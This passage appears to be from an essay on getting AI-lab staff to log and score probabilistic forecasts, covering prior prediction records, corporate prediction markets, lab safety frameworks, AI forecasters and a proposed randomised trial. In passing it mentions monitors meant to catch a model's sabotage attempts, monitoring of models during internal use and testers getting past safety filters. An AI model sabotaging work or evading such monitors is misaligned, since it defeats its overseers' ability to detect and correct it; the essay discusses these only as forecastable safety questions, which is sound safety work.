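The record doesn't show whether the dashboards helped, because Prieto does not compare people's forecasts before and after they saw one. The staff may have been well calibrated from the start. They also judged their own predictions, and may have decided unclear cases in their own favor. Of the 1,345 predictions that were due, they had not yet marked 487 and had left another 115 unassessed, so the 743 they scored may not be typical.

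GiveWell has a smaller record, with 660 forecasts made by its researchers from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had resolved when it reviewed them. Likely events happened slightly less often than the researchers had predicted, and unlikely ones slightly more often. In the 10–20% band, the average forecast was 17%, and 25% of the events happened. GiveWell also noticed that its staff and grantees, like the investigators who ran clinical trials, were often too optimistic about timelines. Lessons like this were more useful to GiveWell than the score. It planned to repeat the review every year and train its researchers.

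### A market inside a company

Companies can also collect forecasts by letting employees bet. Google opened an internal prediction market in 2005, where staff used play money to trade on questions such as how many people would use Gmail. The economists Bo Cowgill, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz reported that about 1,500 employees traded in the first two and a half years, fewer than a quarter of those with accounts. Prizes cost about $10,000 every three months, less than the value of the staff time the market took up.

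In a 2015 study of markets at Google, Ford and a third company, Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that the market forecasts had up to 25% less squared error than forecasts by the companies' experts. Google's market was too optimistic. The markets improved over time, partly because weaker traders left, so the improvement doesn't show that individuals learned.

A prediction market suits an AI lab less well than a simple form on which people write probabilities. A trade shows only that the trader thought the price was too high or too low, so it is hard to chart that trader's calibration. A market could also let some employees profit from a safety failure they could have prevented.

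### What labs publish about their forecasts

AI labs already make forecasts in their safety reviews, but they often state them in words rather than numbers. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, "may meet" the company's threshold for critical hacking ability. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet it.

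That is unusually fast feedback on an important safety question, but "may" was consistent with either outcome. If ten staff members had each spent a few minutes writing down a probability in August, OpenAI would have had ten scored predictions in September.

OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. It also records its justification for accepting the remaining risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. The framework includes a yearly review of whether it is still adequate, but no step for checking old probability estimates against what happened.

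Labs could log predictions about the conditions that a safety justification depends on. For example, if a justification depends on testers finding no reliable way around a filter, the lab could record a 15% chance that someone will find one within three months. The lab still couldn't score its estimate of catastrophic harm, but it would learn whether the assumptions behind that estimate fail more often than its staff expect.

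Other companies may soon make similar forecasts. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting of companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They discussed how to estimate when AI systems will reach more dangerous levels of capability, and whether to combine the companies' estimates into one for the industry. Dated estimates would be easy to score if the companies agreed on which tests would settle them.

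Google DeepMind has used superforecasters to predict risks from one of its models, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Outside forecasters have less reason than staff to defend a project, but they usually know less about it.

### Where a lab could add predictions

Staff could record forecasts at several points in OpenAI's review process. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, and an internal safety group reviews both. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company handles a model during research, internal use and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains.

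| Before this step | Staff could predict | When they would know |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | The model's score on each test | Days or weeks |
| Attacks on the safeguards by hired testers | Whether the testers will get past a filter within 40 hours | About a week |
| Internal use | How many confirmed alerts the monitors will raise in the first month | A month |
| Public release | Whether users will find a serious failure that testing missed | Several months |

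The forecasts about internal use look especially practical. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI tests a model's tendencies before internal use by replaying records of its staff's coding work. It then monitors the model during internal use and reviews the alerts before public release. A lab that does this already collects the outcomes, so it only has to ask people for their predictions first.

Staff should predict test scores rather than official decisions about thresholds. OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it can't rule out that the model has done so. This is a sensible precaution, but if such decisions settled forecasts, a person who correctly doubted that the model was that capable would get a bad score.

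Predictions could also become part of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an aspiration, but argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue certain kinds of advanced training. A safety case might rest on the claim that a monitor catches 95% of sabotage attempts. A lab that had logged similar claims in the past could report how often they had held up under testing. That record would help readers judge the 95% figure, but not whether the safety case had overlooked some other danger.

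For each question, about five people should write down their probabilities before they discuss it, and the lab should use the median. In the existential risk tournament, the median forecast was far more accurate than individual forecasts. But colleagues who read the same internal documents will share many errors, so the lab should expect a smaller gain in accuracy.

Someone outside the team should judge the outcomes. This recommendation is an inference, but Open Philanthropy's experience supports it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate the company's models and safeguards from inside. Assessors like these could also rule on disputed predictions. They would need to see the criteria before the results and have no stake in whether the model passes.

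Labs should keep a separate record of warnings that led to action, because a forecast can look wrong when the action prevented the predicted harm. The lab can often check such a forecast by having testers attack the model in a closed environment without the new safeguard, then score the forecast on the result. If no such test is possible, the lab should leave the forecast unscored. The therapy trials suggest that a timely warning can help even if the person who receives it never becomes a better forecaster.

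### Reputation and secrecy

People may write cautious forecasts if they know a manager will read them, which may be why the Canadian analysts were underconfident. Open Philanthropy's staff, by contrast, have a reason to sound optimistic, because they make predictions in the same document that argues for a grant.

A lab could keep scores out of decisions about pay and promotion, and show individual results only to the person concerned. But complete privacy might remove the accountability that made people careful. As a compromise, a colleague could read each entry and question its reasons, while only the researcher sees the score. No trial has tested that arrangement.

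Prizes can also give forecasters a reason to exaggerate their confidence. If only the best score in a short contest wins, a forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely may have a better chance of winning by writing 95%, because the winner will probably be someone who made extreme forecasts and got lucky. The Brier score rewards honest forecasts only when forecasters are aiming for the best average score rather than first place.

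Labs will not want to publish forecasts about unreleased models. They could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each log, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. When a lab later reveals the log, outsiders can recompute the code and confirm that nobody rewrote the predictions after the results came in. The lab should add random characters to each log before making the code, or outsiders could work out short entries by trying every likely probability. It should also announce in advance when it will reveal each log, because otherwise it could reveal only the flattering ones.

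### AI forecasters as a cheap comparison

AI systems can now provide a cheap second opinion. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one how likely it was that American respiratory infections would fall by half by 2040. It answered 7%, with 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. A competing system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement doesn't show that any of them was right, but at $8 each, a researcher could buy a comparison for all 120 experiments for less than $1,000.

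The best AI forecasters are close to the best people on ordinary questions about world events. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty such questions, humans took the first two places and an AI came third. According to the essay, the best humans and the best AI systems are too close to tell apart.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, was more sceptical earlier in the year. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that superforecasters still led the overall ranking on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people. They led by a wide margin on questions from prediction markets. The company has an obvious interest, but its criticisms of the benchmark are reasonable. The superforecasters answered only one round of questions, in 2024, and the AI systems answer different ones, so the comparison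 depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Most of the questions resolved so far were also short-range and had plenty of data, which suits AI.

A researcher could compare the forecasts in their log with those of an AI forecaster that reads only a description of each experiment. The AI lacks the researcher's experience with the model, so if its Brier score is as good, that experience isn't improving the researcher's forecasts. The researcher should write down their own probability before looking at the AI's, or the two won't be independent. Confidential experiments would need an AI forecaster that runs inside the lab.

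An AI forecaster is a much weaker check on long-range risks. The essay's author also asked two systems how likely the United States and China were to agree on a treaty to slow down AI, with checks on data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. The author, who supports such a treaty, was not persuaded, because AI forecasters have little record on such unusual questions, but admits that this is an awkward position for someone who worries that others won't trust AI forecasts enough. Alignment researchers will also be tempted to accept the comparison only when they like the answer, so they should decide beforehand which kinds of question they will use it for.

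### A trial of the whole practice

A randomised trial could test the practice on the people it is meant for. Researchers from several labs would run their normal experiments for a year, and a lottery would assign each of them to one of three groups:

- The first group would record no predictions for nine months.
- The second group would log a probability, a criterion and a reason before each experiment.
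- The third group would do the same, and would also see its calibration every three months and write down a correction.

In the last three months, everyone would log predictions, and judges who didn't know which group each person was in would decide the unclear outcomes. Comparing the groups without summaries would show whether logging helps by itself. Comparing the two groups that logged all year would show whether the summaries add anything. The organisers could also have a colleague read the entries of a random half of the people in those two groups, to test the effect of accountability separately.

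Suppose each group had 60 researchers who each made 30 predictions in the final period, and any two predictions by the same person had a correlation of 0.05. The trial could then detect a difference of about seven percentage points in overconfidence. That is a large effect, about as big as the reduction among Stone and Opel's students, and detecting it would take 180 researchers in total. Labs could combine smaller trials if they used the same form. Some researchers may start out underconfident, and their improvement would offset other people's in the average overconfidence, so the organisers should also compare Brier scores.

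Everyone should also answer the same twenty questions about benchmark scores and model releases over the following year. Because all three groups would be predicting the same outcomes, one surprising model release would be less likely to distort the comparison. If researchers who saw their calibration became better at predicting experimental results but no better at these year-long questions, labs would have direct evidence that the skill doesn't carry over to forecasts a year ahead, which would make it even less likely to carry over to forecasts about 2045.
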